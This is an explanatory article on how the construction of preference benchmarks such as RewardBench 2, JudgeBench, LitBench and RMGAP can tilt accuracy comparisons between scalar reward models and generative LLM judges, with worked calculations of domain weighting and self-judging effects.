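# How the construction of preference benchmarks favours generative judges or scalar reward models

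## Scalar reward models, generative judges and the benchmarks that compare them

An evaluator is a model that picks the best of several responses to a prompt. Language model developers need evaluators because most chatbot requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key that a program could use to check the response, and paying people to grade every response from a training run would cost too much. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, usually as preference pairs (a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected), and rely on an evaluator to extend those comparisons to new text.

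Evaluators are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became famous with ChatGPT. The evaluator scores responses written by the model in training, and an optimisation algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares the evaluator to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, because both supply the reward, but developers have to learn the evaluator from data. Developers also use evaluators for best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, and for data filtering, where they keep only high-scoring text for a later training run. In tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an evaluator replaces human readers in judging which of two finished chatbots answers better.

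A scalar reward model outputs a number for each response, while a generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Preference benchmarks rank both on one leaderboard, and specialists disagree about which kind does better. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on such tests. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one of each from the same small base model on the same preference data, and the generative one did much better. Both can be right, because Lambert is describing published models, each with its own training data. Benchmark construction is another source of disagreement, since it can change the scores of the two kinds of model by different amounts.

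### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers build a scalar reward model by adding a small linear layer to an ordinary language model. The layer maps the network's internal state at the last token of the text (a token is a word or a piece of one) to a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Surveys such as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) call this design discriminative, as opposed to generative.

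The number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that observed preferences are noisy signs of that strength. If the strengths are $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

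Training adjusts the network so that the labels in the preference data become as probable as possible. For a single pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the model gives 2.0 to the chosen response and 0.5 to the rejected one. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the label a probability of $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the probability would be 0.18, the loss would be 1.70, and the gradient on each score would be about four and a half times as large. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same figures, because the formula uses only the difference.

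A scalar reward model's raw scores are of little use for comparing responses to different prompts. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the model could add 10 to its score for every response to a cooking prompt without changing its loss.

Some developers instead fit the model to absolute quality ratings (on a scale of 1 to 5, say) with a regression loss. Zhilin Wang (2025) notes in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* that developers can use the resulting model in the same way as a Bradley-Terry model. Others feed the network both responses at once and have it output one number for the pair.

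### Generative judges

A generative judge keeps the language model's ability to write. Lambert reprints a typical prompt from MT-Bench, an early chatbot test. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, lists qualities to weigh (helpfulness, accuracy, depth and so on), and warns against favouring the longer response or the one that comes first. After reading the user's question and the two responses, the model has to write a short explanation and then a bracketed A, B, or C (for a tie), which a few lines of code extract.

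A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf model such as GPT-4o that is given instructions but no training for the task, while a trained generative judge has been trained for it. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms, but *RightDiff* (2026) reserves the first term for trained models and lists prompted ones as a separate family. In the simplest training method, which Wang and colleagues describe, the model sees the instructions, the prompt and both responses. The loss is $-\log \pi(l \mid s)$, where $s$ is all of that text and $\pi(l \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct letter $l$.

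Training the reasoning as well takes extra steps, because preference data normally don't include reasoning. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) have the model write eight judgements for each pair and sort them by whether the verdict matches the label. If all eight agree, they prompt the model again, once with a true hint about which response is better and once with a false one, to get a judgement in favour of each response. They then train the model to prefer its own correct judgements to its incorrect ones. On text-writing tasks, their judge scored 72.4%, against 69.4% for a scalar reward model trained on the same data and base model. They found no significant difference on mathematics (85.0% against 84.8%) or code (70.1% against 69.4%).

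Some systems combine features of scalar reward models and generative judges. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that first outputs only A or B. It then checks its confidence by measuring the gap between the probabilities of the two letters and their combined probability. If both fall below a threshold, the system appends a trigger word and the model reasons before giving a second verdict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call the fast mode scalar-style, but unlike a scalar reward model, it takes both responses together and outputs a letter. Uncertainty-Router, another hybrid they tested against, uses a small reward model and passes doubtful pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

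The fast-slow model also gives a rough idea of how much reasoning helps, since both modes run on the same network. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the slow mode scored 4.4 points higher than the fast mode on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It scored about 8 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether models detect subtle errors and avoid being distracted by style, and about 7 points higher on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with objectively correct answers. The final stage of training optimised only the slow mode, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of reasoning somewhat.

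### Where the two kinds differ

A scalar reward model normally scores one response at a time, while a generative judge normally sees the candidates side by side. But a judge can also rate a single response out of ten, and a scalar model can take a pair. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies models separately by whether they are scalar or generative and by whether they assess responses individually or together. Seeing both responses does not seem to help a scalar model much. Ye and colleagues trained one both ways, and the results differed by 0.2 points on every task. When a judge compares responses, the order in which it reads them can affect its verdict. Its verdicts can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible when each response has a single score.

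Scalar reward models also score more finely than generative judges. A scalar reward model almost never gives two long texts exactly the same score, so it nearly always produces a winner, even if the margin is meaningless. A judge's verdict is one of two or three letters, or a whole number on a short scale. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked judges to rate responses from 1 to 10 and found that they often gave the same rating to several responses to one prompt.

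The probability of a judge's verdict token gives a finer score than the token itself. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the score as the logarithm of that probability. This works less well after a chain of thought (reasoning text that the model writes before its verdict). Wang and colleagues report that once the reasoning favours A, the probability of the letter A is often close to 1, whether A was slightly better or far better.

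Scalar reward models also need less compute than reasoning judges. A scalar model needs one pass through the network per response, while a reasoning judge generates hundreds of tokens, each with its own pass. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores from a scalar model, but 120 verdicts from a judge that compares every pair. In mid-2025 Zhilin Wang considered scalar models the only class fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning. Hybrids avoid some of this computation, but how much depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter fast-slow model saved 39% of its tokens on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where its confidence was rarely high enough to skip the reasoning.

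The last difference is that outsiders can often find out more about how scalar reward models were trained. Many of these models come with a named preference data set, so researchers can trace its effects. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on one base model with two public data sets, the best model from the first set scored 75.4% on factual accuracy and the best from the second scored 62.5%. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the developers do not publish what went into them. The difference is one of degree, since some trained judges also use public preference data (Ye and colleagues released a version that does), and a scalar reward model retains whatever its base model learned before the preference stage.

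### Accuracy and tilt

A preference benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label that marks the best one. Accuracy is the share of items on which the evaluator's choice matches the label. A scalar reward model's choice is the response it scores highest, whatever the margin, so scores of 2.0 and 1.99 count the same as 2.0 and 0.5. Random guessing yields 50% accuracy on pairs and 25% on RewardBench 2, where most items have one correct response among four.

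RewardBench 2 is much harder than its predecessor, and models score about 20 points lower on it. A fall of that size may look like bad news for whichever kind of evaluator one has in mind, but it has no bearing on the comparison unless the two kinds fall by different amounts. Take two invented evaluators and two versions of an invented benchmark:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | 90% | 70% |
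| Generative judge | 86% | 66% |

Version 2 is 20 points harder for both, and the scalar model leads by 4 points on either version. Now change the last cell from 66% to 74%. The second version is still harder for both evaluators, but the judge now leads by 4 where it used to trail by 4. That is a tilt: a construction choice tilts a comparison if changing it, with the evaluators held fixed, changes the score gap between the two kinds. With $J$ for the judge's accuracy and $S$ for the scalar model's, its size is

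$$T = (J_2 - S_2) - (J_1 - S_1),$$

which is 0 in the table and 8 points towards the judge after the change.

A benchmark's tilt towards generative judges or scalar reward models can only be measured against an alternative design, because no benchmark is neutral. This tilt is not necessarily a fault. If a team wants an evaluator for mathematics, a mathematics benchmark should favour whichever kind is better at mathematics. But it is a mistake to repeat a result that depends on a particular design choice as a general fact about judges or reward models.

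Two things can produce a change in the gap that means less than it appears to. Gaps stretch as scores move away from the ceiling: if both evaluators make three times as many errors on a new version, a lead of 98 to 94 becomes a lead of 94 to 82, though the ratio of their errors is the same as before. It is worth looking at error rates along with the gap. The other problem is noise. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so an accuracy of 70% on it carries a standard error of about 2.4 points. Estimating $T$ from two benchmarks of that size involves four such accuracies, and if their errors are independent the standard error is about 5 points. An 8-point tilt would then be hard to tell from chance. (Evaluators that answer the same items tend to fail on the same ones, which shrinks the error somewhat.)

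The gap varies across real benchmarks. Wu and colleagues report scores for two evaluators built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. One is Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, and the other is their own judge in the mode that always reasons.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Fast-slow model, always reasoning (judge) | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
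| Judge minus scalar | −1.8 | +5.6 | −1.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that scalar models do well on simple tasks and that judges have a clear advantage on benchmarks that require reasoning. The RM-Bench results fit that conclusion, but the JudgeBench results do not, at least for this pair. The scalar model's 73.4 is the highest JudgeBench score in their comparison. Its training data may explain that score, since they report that it learned from 20 million annotations, while the judge had 20,000 training examples. But the evaluators are the same in all three columns, so training data alone cannot explain why the gap between them changes by 7.4 points between RewardBench and RM-Bench. Some difference between the benchmarks affects the two evaluators differently, but the table cannot show which one, because the prompts, responses and labels all differ at once.

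Wrong comparisons matter because teams use these leaderboards to choose a model's training signal. Even an accurate ranking is an imperfect guide to that choice, and a biased one adds further error. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. One reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to 54.5, while another that scored 55.6 raised it to 60.7. They attribute the difference mainly to the first reward model having come from a different base model than the one being trained. Wang and colleagues likewise saw most of their judge's lead disappear when they used it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

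### The steps in building a benchmark

Each step in the construction works on what the previous ones left behind, so a filter, for example, can only remove items that the earlier choices produced. In order, the builders make these decisions:

1. Which prompts to include. They may write new ones, collect them from real users or reuse an existing test, and the mix of subjects decides how often reasoning can settle the matter.
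2. Where the responses come from. One model or many may write them, and the rejected ones may contain natural mistakes or deliberate ones.
3. Who or what labels the better response. The options include human annotators, a program that checks the answer, and another language model.
4. Which items to discard. Malik and colleagues went from around 3,000 prompts to 1,865, and filters of this kind often use a strong model to decide what stays.
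5. Whether to check for overlap with training data. The builders can search known preference data for their own prompts and responses, but they cannot search data that nobody has published.
6. How to turn outputs into a score. They have to settle what a judge sees in a single call, in which order it sees the responses, and how much a tie is worth.

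## Choosing prompts that reasoning can or cannot check

One item in RewardBench 2 asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response calls it acute and scalene. All three rejected responses call it obtuse, and two justify this by claiming that 80 is more than 90. A generative judge that reasons can write down that every angle is below 90°, conclude that the triangle is acute, and look for the response with that answer, without comparing the responses to each other. A scalar reward model can't write out these steps and must reach its score in a single pass through the network, although the steps written in the response give it some help.

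A request for a letter of condolence gives a judge nothing to work out in this way. Questions of fact fall in between, because a judge that hasn't learned when a treaty was signed will seldom get the date by reasoning longer. The builders' choice of prompts therefore determines how often reasoning can help.

### Judging by solving

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of this mechanism. Its 350 pairs cover four categories: 154 college-level exam questions in subjects from law to physics ("knowledge"), 98 logic puzzles and similar problems ("reasoning"), 56 problems from mathematics competitions and 42 from programming contests. Every question has an answer that a program can check, and each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.

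Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two judging prompts. One asked only for the better response, with no explanation. The other asked GPT-4o to answer the question itself before analysing the two responses. The second prompt raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 50.6% on knowledge, from 48.0% to 54.1% on reasoning and from 66.1% to 75.0% on mathematics. It made no real difference on coding (61.9% against 59.5%, a difference of one pair out of 42).

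If a model judges responses by solving the question itself, it should judge about as well as it solves. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models answer the questions without seeing any candidate responses, then comparing each model's accuracy at answering with its accuracy at judging.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, solving | 48.7 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
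| GPT-4o, judging | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving | 61.0 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 88.1 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, solving | 48.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judging | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, solving | 33.1 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |

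(The published table has Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round. That is almost certainly a slip, because 63.27% is exactly 62 out of 98 and is not a possible score on 56 questions.)

The overall solving and judging scores match closely for three of the four models. GPT-4o's match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which pushes its solving score towards the middle. The questions were not filtered this way for the other three models, which rank in the same order at solving and judging, but four models is a small sample.

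The match does not hold for coding or mathematics. All four models solved coding problems better than they judged them, by 14 to 38 points, and judged mathematics better than they solved it, by 2 to 27 points. Tan and colleagues infer that errors in mathematics are easier to spot and that code is harder to evaluate. The form of the answers probably contributes. Two responses to a competition problem normally end in different numbers, so a judge can compare them with its own answer or, if it has none, look for the faulty step. Two programs may both be correct and look nothing like the judge's own, so the judge has to trace by hand what each one does to tell them apart.

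Models trained to reason at length are much better at that. The next table compares the scores of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable reasoning effort, with the best score in each category among the five scalar reward models that Tan and colleagues tested.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of five scalar models | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 54.8 |
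| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

By coincidence, o3-mini at low effort tied with the best scalar model in three categories (a different scalar model each time). Raising the effort to high added 20 points on the logic puzzles and 17 on coding, but only 4 or 5 on knowledge and mathematics. On coding, four of the five scalar models scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing. On mathematics, a scalar model with 27 billion parameters came within two questions of o3-mini's best result and beat DeepSeek-R1, which scored 80.4%.

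In this data, the judges' advantage comes mostly from code and logic puzzles, so "questions with checkable answers" is too broad a description of what favours them. Because JudgeBench weights every pair equally, knowledge questions make up 44% of the score and coding questions 12%. If the four categories counted equally, o3-mini at high effort would lead Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best scalar model overall, by 21.2 points instead of 16.6. The large share of knowledge questions may partly explain why the judge built by Wu and colleagues did no better on JudgeBench than the scalar model it was compared with.

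### The six domains of RewardBench 2

A benchmark that mixes checkable prompts with other kinds shows the effect within a single leaderboard. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots, collected with the users' consent. They adapted the prompts for the Safety domain from CoCoNot, a test of when a model should decline a request, and wrote the prompts for Ties themselves. The table compares Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that topped their 2025 results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model they prompted to act as a judge.

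| Domain | Prompts | What separates the correct response | Skywork (scalar) | Gemini (judge) | Judge minus scalar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | −9.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 | −4.4 |
| Math | 183 | Right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 | +12.2 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as it should | 96.7 | 88.1 | −8.6 |
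| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 | −17.9 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers, with no strong favourite | 81.2 | 81.1 | −0.1 |
| Average of the six | | | 84.1 | 79.5 | −4.6 |

The judge leads only on Math. A benchmark built only from the Math prompts would show the judge winning by 12 points, while one built only from the Focus prompts would show the scalar model winning by 18. That is a 30-point difference with the same two evaluators and the same builders. Sampling noise can't explain it, since the 12-point gap on Math, measured on 183 prompts, has a standard error of a little under 4 points.

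Reasoning explains the Math result well enough, but some other rows are harder to explain. The rejected responses in Focus answer a slightly different question. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected response described the bombings' environmental effects. A judge only has to reread the prompt to catch this, so it is odd that Gemini 2.5 Pro fails on one item in five. Other judges do much better on Focus (Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 and LMUnit scored 96.8), so the failure has little to do with generative judges in general.

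Much of the scalar models' strength on Focus comes from their training data. When Malik and colleagues compared two preference data sets, the best model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT with the Skywork data scored 93.7 on Focus, while the best one with the Tulu data scored 71.3, 9 points below Gemini. Both are scalar models. Models seem to learn from the Skywork data what they need to score well on Focus, and many of the scalar models on the leaderboard come from Skywork.

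Malik and colleagues note that the companies hosting some of the judges may have blocked certain Safety requests with their own content filters. A judge would fail any item whose request was blocked, whatever it might have answered. A scalar reward model running on the tester's own machine would not face these filters. The Factuality results are also hard to interpret, because strong language models helped decide which items stayed in.

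The result of comparing two evaluators also depends on which two are chosen. Malik and colleagues publish domain scores for 21 leading models, six of which they class as judges. On average, the judges score about 9 points higher than the other fifteen on both Math and precise instruction following, and 2 or 3 points higher on Factuality and Ties, but 3 points lower on Safety and 5 lower on Focus. This fits the idea that reasoning helps when a model can check something step by step, such as whether any word in a response contains the letter u. Gemini trails on instruction following in the table above only because the Skywork model is an outlier. The next-best non-judge scored 50.6, below both Gemini models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the averages mix small models with very large ones and include only evaluators that did well overall, so they are only a rough check.

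Only some generative judges beat the best scalar model, Skywork, which scores 77.6 on Math. Gemini 2.5 Pro (89.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (85.2) do, while Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of LMUnit score between 71 and 75. The scores of scalar models also vary with how good their base models are at mathematics. When Malik and colleagues trained scalar models on the same combined preference data, one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model known for its mathematics, scored 71.6 on Math. One built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters, scored 69.9. Mathematical prompts favour evaluators that are good at mathematics, whether they get that ability from writing out their reasoning or from a strong base model.

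### How much mathematics reverses the ranking

RewardBench 2's headline score is the plain average of the six domains, so Math carries one sixth of the weight. Suppose it carried a share $w$ instead, and the other five domains split the rest equally. Over those five, the Skywork model averages 85.4 and Gemini 77.4. The totals are then

$$S(w) = 77.6\,w + 85.4\,(1-w), \qquad J(w) = 89.8\,w + 77.4\,(1-w),$$

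and they are equal when

$$w = \frac{8.0}{8.0 + 12.2} \approx 0.40.$$

With equal weights, the scalar model leads by 84.1 to 79.5, but the order reverses once Math carries about 40% of the weight. Malik and colleagues don't report this calculation, which uses their published scores. The threshold would fall to about a third if the true gap on Math were one standard error larger, and rise to about half if it were one standard error smaller.

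The effect of giving Math more weight also depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes the Skywork model only when Math reaches 55% of the weight. Claude Opus 4 trails the Skywork model on Math too, so it never overtakes it at any weighting.

Builders rarely pick a weight like 40% on purpose. They are much more likely to change the balance by adding or dropping a domain. Without Focus, the scalar model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.0, and without Math it would grow to 8.0. RewardBench 2 has no coding domain. If it had one as a seventh equal part, Gemini would need to lead there by about 28 points to draw level overall. That is a lot, but o3-mini's lead over the best scalar model on JudgeBench's coding pairs was 45 points. (Those were older scalar models and only 42 pairs, so the figure may not carry over.)

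Averaging over domains also affects the size of the scalar model's lead. If every prompt counted equally, Focus would have 27% of the weight and Math 10%, and the lead would be 8.3 points instead of 4.6. Weighting domains equally helps the judge here, as it would on JudgeBench, because in both benchmarks the judge's largest lead is in a small domain.

All of these scores date from 2025, and developers have released stronger judges since, so the 40% threshold illustrates a method but is little guide to today's best models. An undated listing from Stanford's AIMS Lab covers 188 evaluators on RewardBench 2 and does not class the benchmark as saturated. It includes results for individual items, so readers can redo the calculation for a particular pair of models.

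### Prompts where taste decides

Creative writing prompts are very different from the triangle question. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 2,480 story pairs from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The story with more upvotes is the chosen one. Because raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality, both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25%. The chosen story also had to be the more recent one, so that time online could not explain its lead. The longer story had won 65% of the time, so Fein, Russo and colleagues removed pairs until the chosen story was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one.

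They then trained both kinds of evaluator on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. The best scalar reward model agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs, as did the best generative judge when it wrote only "A" or "B". A judge trained to reason before its verdict reached 72%, and the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

With the same training data, the two kinds were level, and reasoning lowered the judge's score by 6 points. Fein and colleagues think this happened because the reasoning text adds noise when a model judges a story. Alternatively, their judge may have picked up mistakes from GPT-4.1, which wrote the explanations it learned to reason from and scored only 70% as a judge on the same test. The reasoning judges also improved with size, to as much as 74%, while the judges that wrote only a letter did not, so the gap might disappear in a large enough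 model.

The results for off-the-shelf judges indicate more clearly that reasoning adds little here. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0%, against 70.0% for the same company's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 70.0%, against 70.2% for GPT-4.1. Neither difference is close to o3-mini's 20-point gain on logic puzzles.

Learning the taste of that particular forum helped models on LitBench. This matters for leaderboards because every scalar reward model has learned from somebody's preferences, whereas a prompted judge has not been trained for the task. If a benchmark's subjective prompts reflect preferences like the ones in common training sets, the scalar models will have an advantage that has little to do with their scalar form and may vanish on prompts that reflect some other taste. Fein and colleagues ran their best model on five other tests of writing preferences,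 most of which use text written or edited by language models. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, close to guessing, and 67% on the fifth. They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked crowdworkers to choose between the stories that the scalar model had ranked best and worst. The crowdworkers agreed with the model 56% of the time.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, used a different design and also found that generative evaluators do relatively badly on writing prompts. They filtered 5,551 requests from existing data sets down to 3,371, from which they built 1,097 test items in four domains. For each item, language models wrote four responses that differed in how formal, detailed or technical they were. For each response, the models then wrote a new prompt that only that response would suit. The evaluator has to match the responses to these prompts.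 In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a user drafting legal documents needs the terse, formal definition, and a user preparing a talk for teenagers needs the chatty one.

The table shows how often three evaluators preferred the intended response to one of the others. The scalar model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-235B, a large chat model, wrote out a ranking of the four responses. The third evaluator scored each response by the probability that Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, would answer "YES" when asked whether the response is good.

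| | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork (scalar) | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking | 72.2 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "YES" | 70.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.9 |

The two generative evaluators, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-7B, score lowest on Writing, while the scalar model scores lowest on Reasoning. Switching from Writing prompts to Reasoning prompts therefore shifts the comparison with the scalar model by 7 points in favour of Qwen3-235B and by 5 points in favour of Qwen2.5-7B. The same pattern holds for most of the 22 set-ups in the full results, with Writing the lowest domain for 13 of the 14 generative set-ups and Reasoning the lowest for six of the eight scalar models. Two of the three exceptions scored near chance in every domain.

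Zhou and Li checked that all four responses to each mathematics or coding prompt in RMGAP were correct. The responses differ only in style, so being able to solve the problem doesn't help a judge choose between them and cannot explain why judges do well on these prompts. Two of the generative methods, including the "YES" method, only read off probabilities and involve no written reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that length explains the difference between domains. Responses in the Writing domain average 1,454 tokens, nearly three times as many as in Reasoning, and they think that long texts distract generative models from the style that the prompt calls for. They did not test this, for instance by comparing short and long responses within Writing. The cause of the tilt in RMGAP is therefore unknown, and benchmark builders cannot assume that a domain labelled "reasoning" measures reasoning.

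### When a reasoning-heavy mix is the right one

One reply is that a benchmark full of mathematics and code isn't biased towards judges. Correctness matters more than style, so if judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they should score higher. Tan and colleagues make a similar argument. They rank what an evaluator should look for, with following the instructions first, correctness second and style last, and they point out that crowdworkers often pick the more plausible or longer response when a question is too hard for them. On this view, a benchmark of casual chat prompts is the biased one, because it rewards evaluators for making the same mistakes as crowdworkers.

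This is partly right, because a team that needs an evaluator for physics problems should test it on physics problems. But the argument supports objective labels, which don't in themselves favour judges. Malik and colleagues also chose their prompts so that one response is demonstrably better, and the Skywork model still leads Gemini 2.5 Pro in five of six domains. A benchmark favours judges when it has a high proportion of problems that they can work through, and the right proportion depends on what people will use the evaluator for.

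For training, that proportion may be lower than the share of mathematics and code in a chatbot's traffic, because developers who have an answer key can use a program to mark answers instead of an evaluator. Fein and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, and built LitBench because it doesn't work for stories. JudgeBench, by contrast, consists entirely of questions that a program can mark, since its builders needed the answers to label the pairs. Benchmarks built this way are full of prompts for which a developer with an answer key least needs an evaluator. Evaluators are more useful on such prompts after training, since a user who asks for help with a proof supplies no answer key, and a system that generates several attempts still has to choose one.

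Checking which benchmark scores predict useful results does not settle which prompts a benchmark should include, because someone still has to choose the tests that measure those results. Malik and colleagues ran such a check for best-of-N sampling, with 113 reward models each choosing among 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result. Math scores predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well, while Focus and Ties scores predicted less. But two of the seven tests consist of mathematics problems, one of programming tasks and one of difficult reasoning puzzles. None directly tests what Focus and Ties measure, as Malik and colleagues point out, and a different set of tests might have favoured different domains.

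Taking prompts from real users doesn't fix the proportions either. Malik and colleagues drew on real conversations, but they sorted the prompts by topic, filtered them and gave each domain the same weight, so Math counts for a sixth of the score however often users ask about mathematics. Builders can publish the domain scores, as Malik and colleagues did, so that readers can apply their own weights. For a team whose prompts are 10% mathematics and otherwise spread evenly over the other five domains, the Skywork model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 points. If mathematics makes up half the prompts instead, Gemini leads by 2 points, which is too small a lead to be conclusive with 183 Math prompts.

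## Writing the responses to be compared

A benchmark item pairs a prompt with a better response and at least one worse one. These responses usually differ in more than quality. One may be longer, have headings or come from a model with a recognisable style. If such a difference correlates with the label, an evaluator can score well by detecting it. Whether this helps generative judges or scalar reward models depends on how many models write the responses, how the mistakes get into the worse ones, and whether the responses match in style.

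### One generator or several

The easiest way to get a better and a worse response is to have a strong model write one and a weak model the other. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that RewardBench typically works this way, which lets an evaluator succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. Wu and colleagues mention a more specific clue, a known flaw in RewardBench's mathematics items. The chosen response often puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the words "# Answer". They say this favours reward models trained on preference data generated by GPT-4. A scalar reward model can learn such a cue from thousands of training pairs, while a judge that checks the mathematics doesn't need it.

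Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in JudgeBench by having one model, GPT-4o, write both responses. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Take questions from an existing test that has an answer key and a program for checking answers.
2. Sample several responses to each question from GPT-4o.
3. Grade each response with the program and again with GPT-4o-mini, and drop it if the two disagree. (Most disagreements came from correct answers in a format that the program couldn't read.)
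4. Drop every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For the rest, pair a correct response with an incorrect one.

The last step removes most of the questions, because GPT-4o gave a mix of right and wrong answers to only 347 of 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level test. Tan and colleagues drew the benchmark's 154 knowledge pairs from these, 11 for each of 14 subjects.

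The paper gives three reasons for using a single generator. A weaker model's errors might be too easy to spot, differences in style between two models would let judges choose on grounds other than correctness, and judges tend to favour their own model's text, a bias that is hard to measure when several models contribute. The method at least equalised length, with correct responses averaging 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561.

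Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method handicaps GPT-4o as a judge. If GPT-4o judges by solving the question itself, it will be unreliable on the questions that survive the last step, while another model may solve many of them easily. To measure the effect, they reran the pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, which produced 270 pairs.

| | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
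| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Claude leads by 7.7 points on response pairs written by GPT-4o and trails by 9.1 points on pairs it wrote itself. Changing which model wrote the responses therefore shifted the gap by 16.8 points, with a standard error of a little under 6.

Two effects are mixed together here, because Claude's pairs are also harder for GPT-4o. They can be separated by assuming that each model loses the same number of points, $p$, when it judges its own pairs. Add up the two scores on the other model's pairs, then subtract the two scores on a model's own pairs. Each judge and each set of pairs appears once in both sums, so differences in ability and difficulty cancel out:

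$$2p = (64.3 + 53.9) - (56.6 + 44.8) = 16.8, \qquad p = 8.4.$$

On this estimate, judging its own pairs lowers a model's score by about 8 points, and either judge scores about 11 points lower on Claude's pairs than on GPT-4o's. Tan and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to Claude's stronger reasoning, which makes its wrong responses harder to tell from its right ones. Two models are too few to test whether the self-judging penalty is the same for both.

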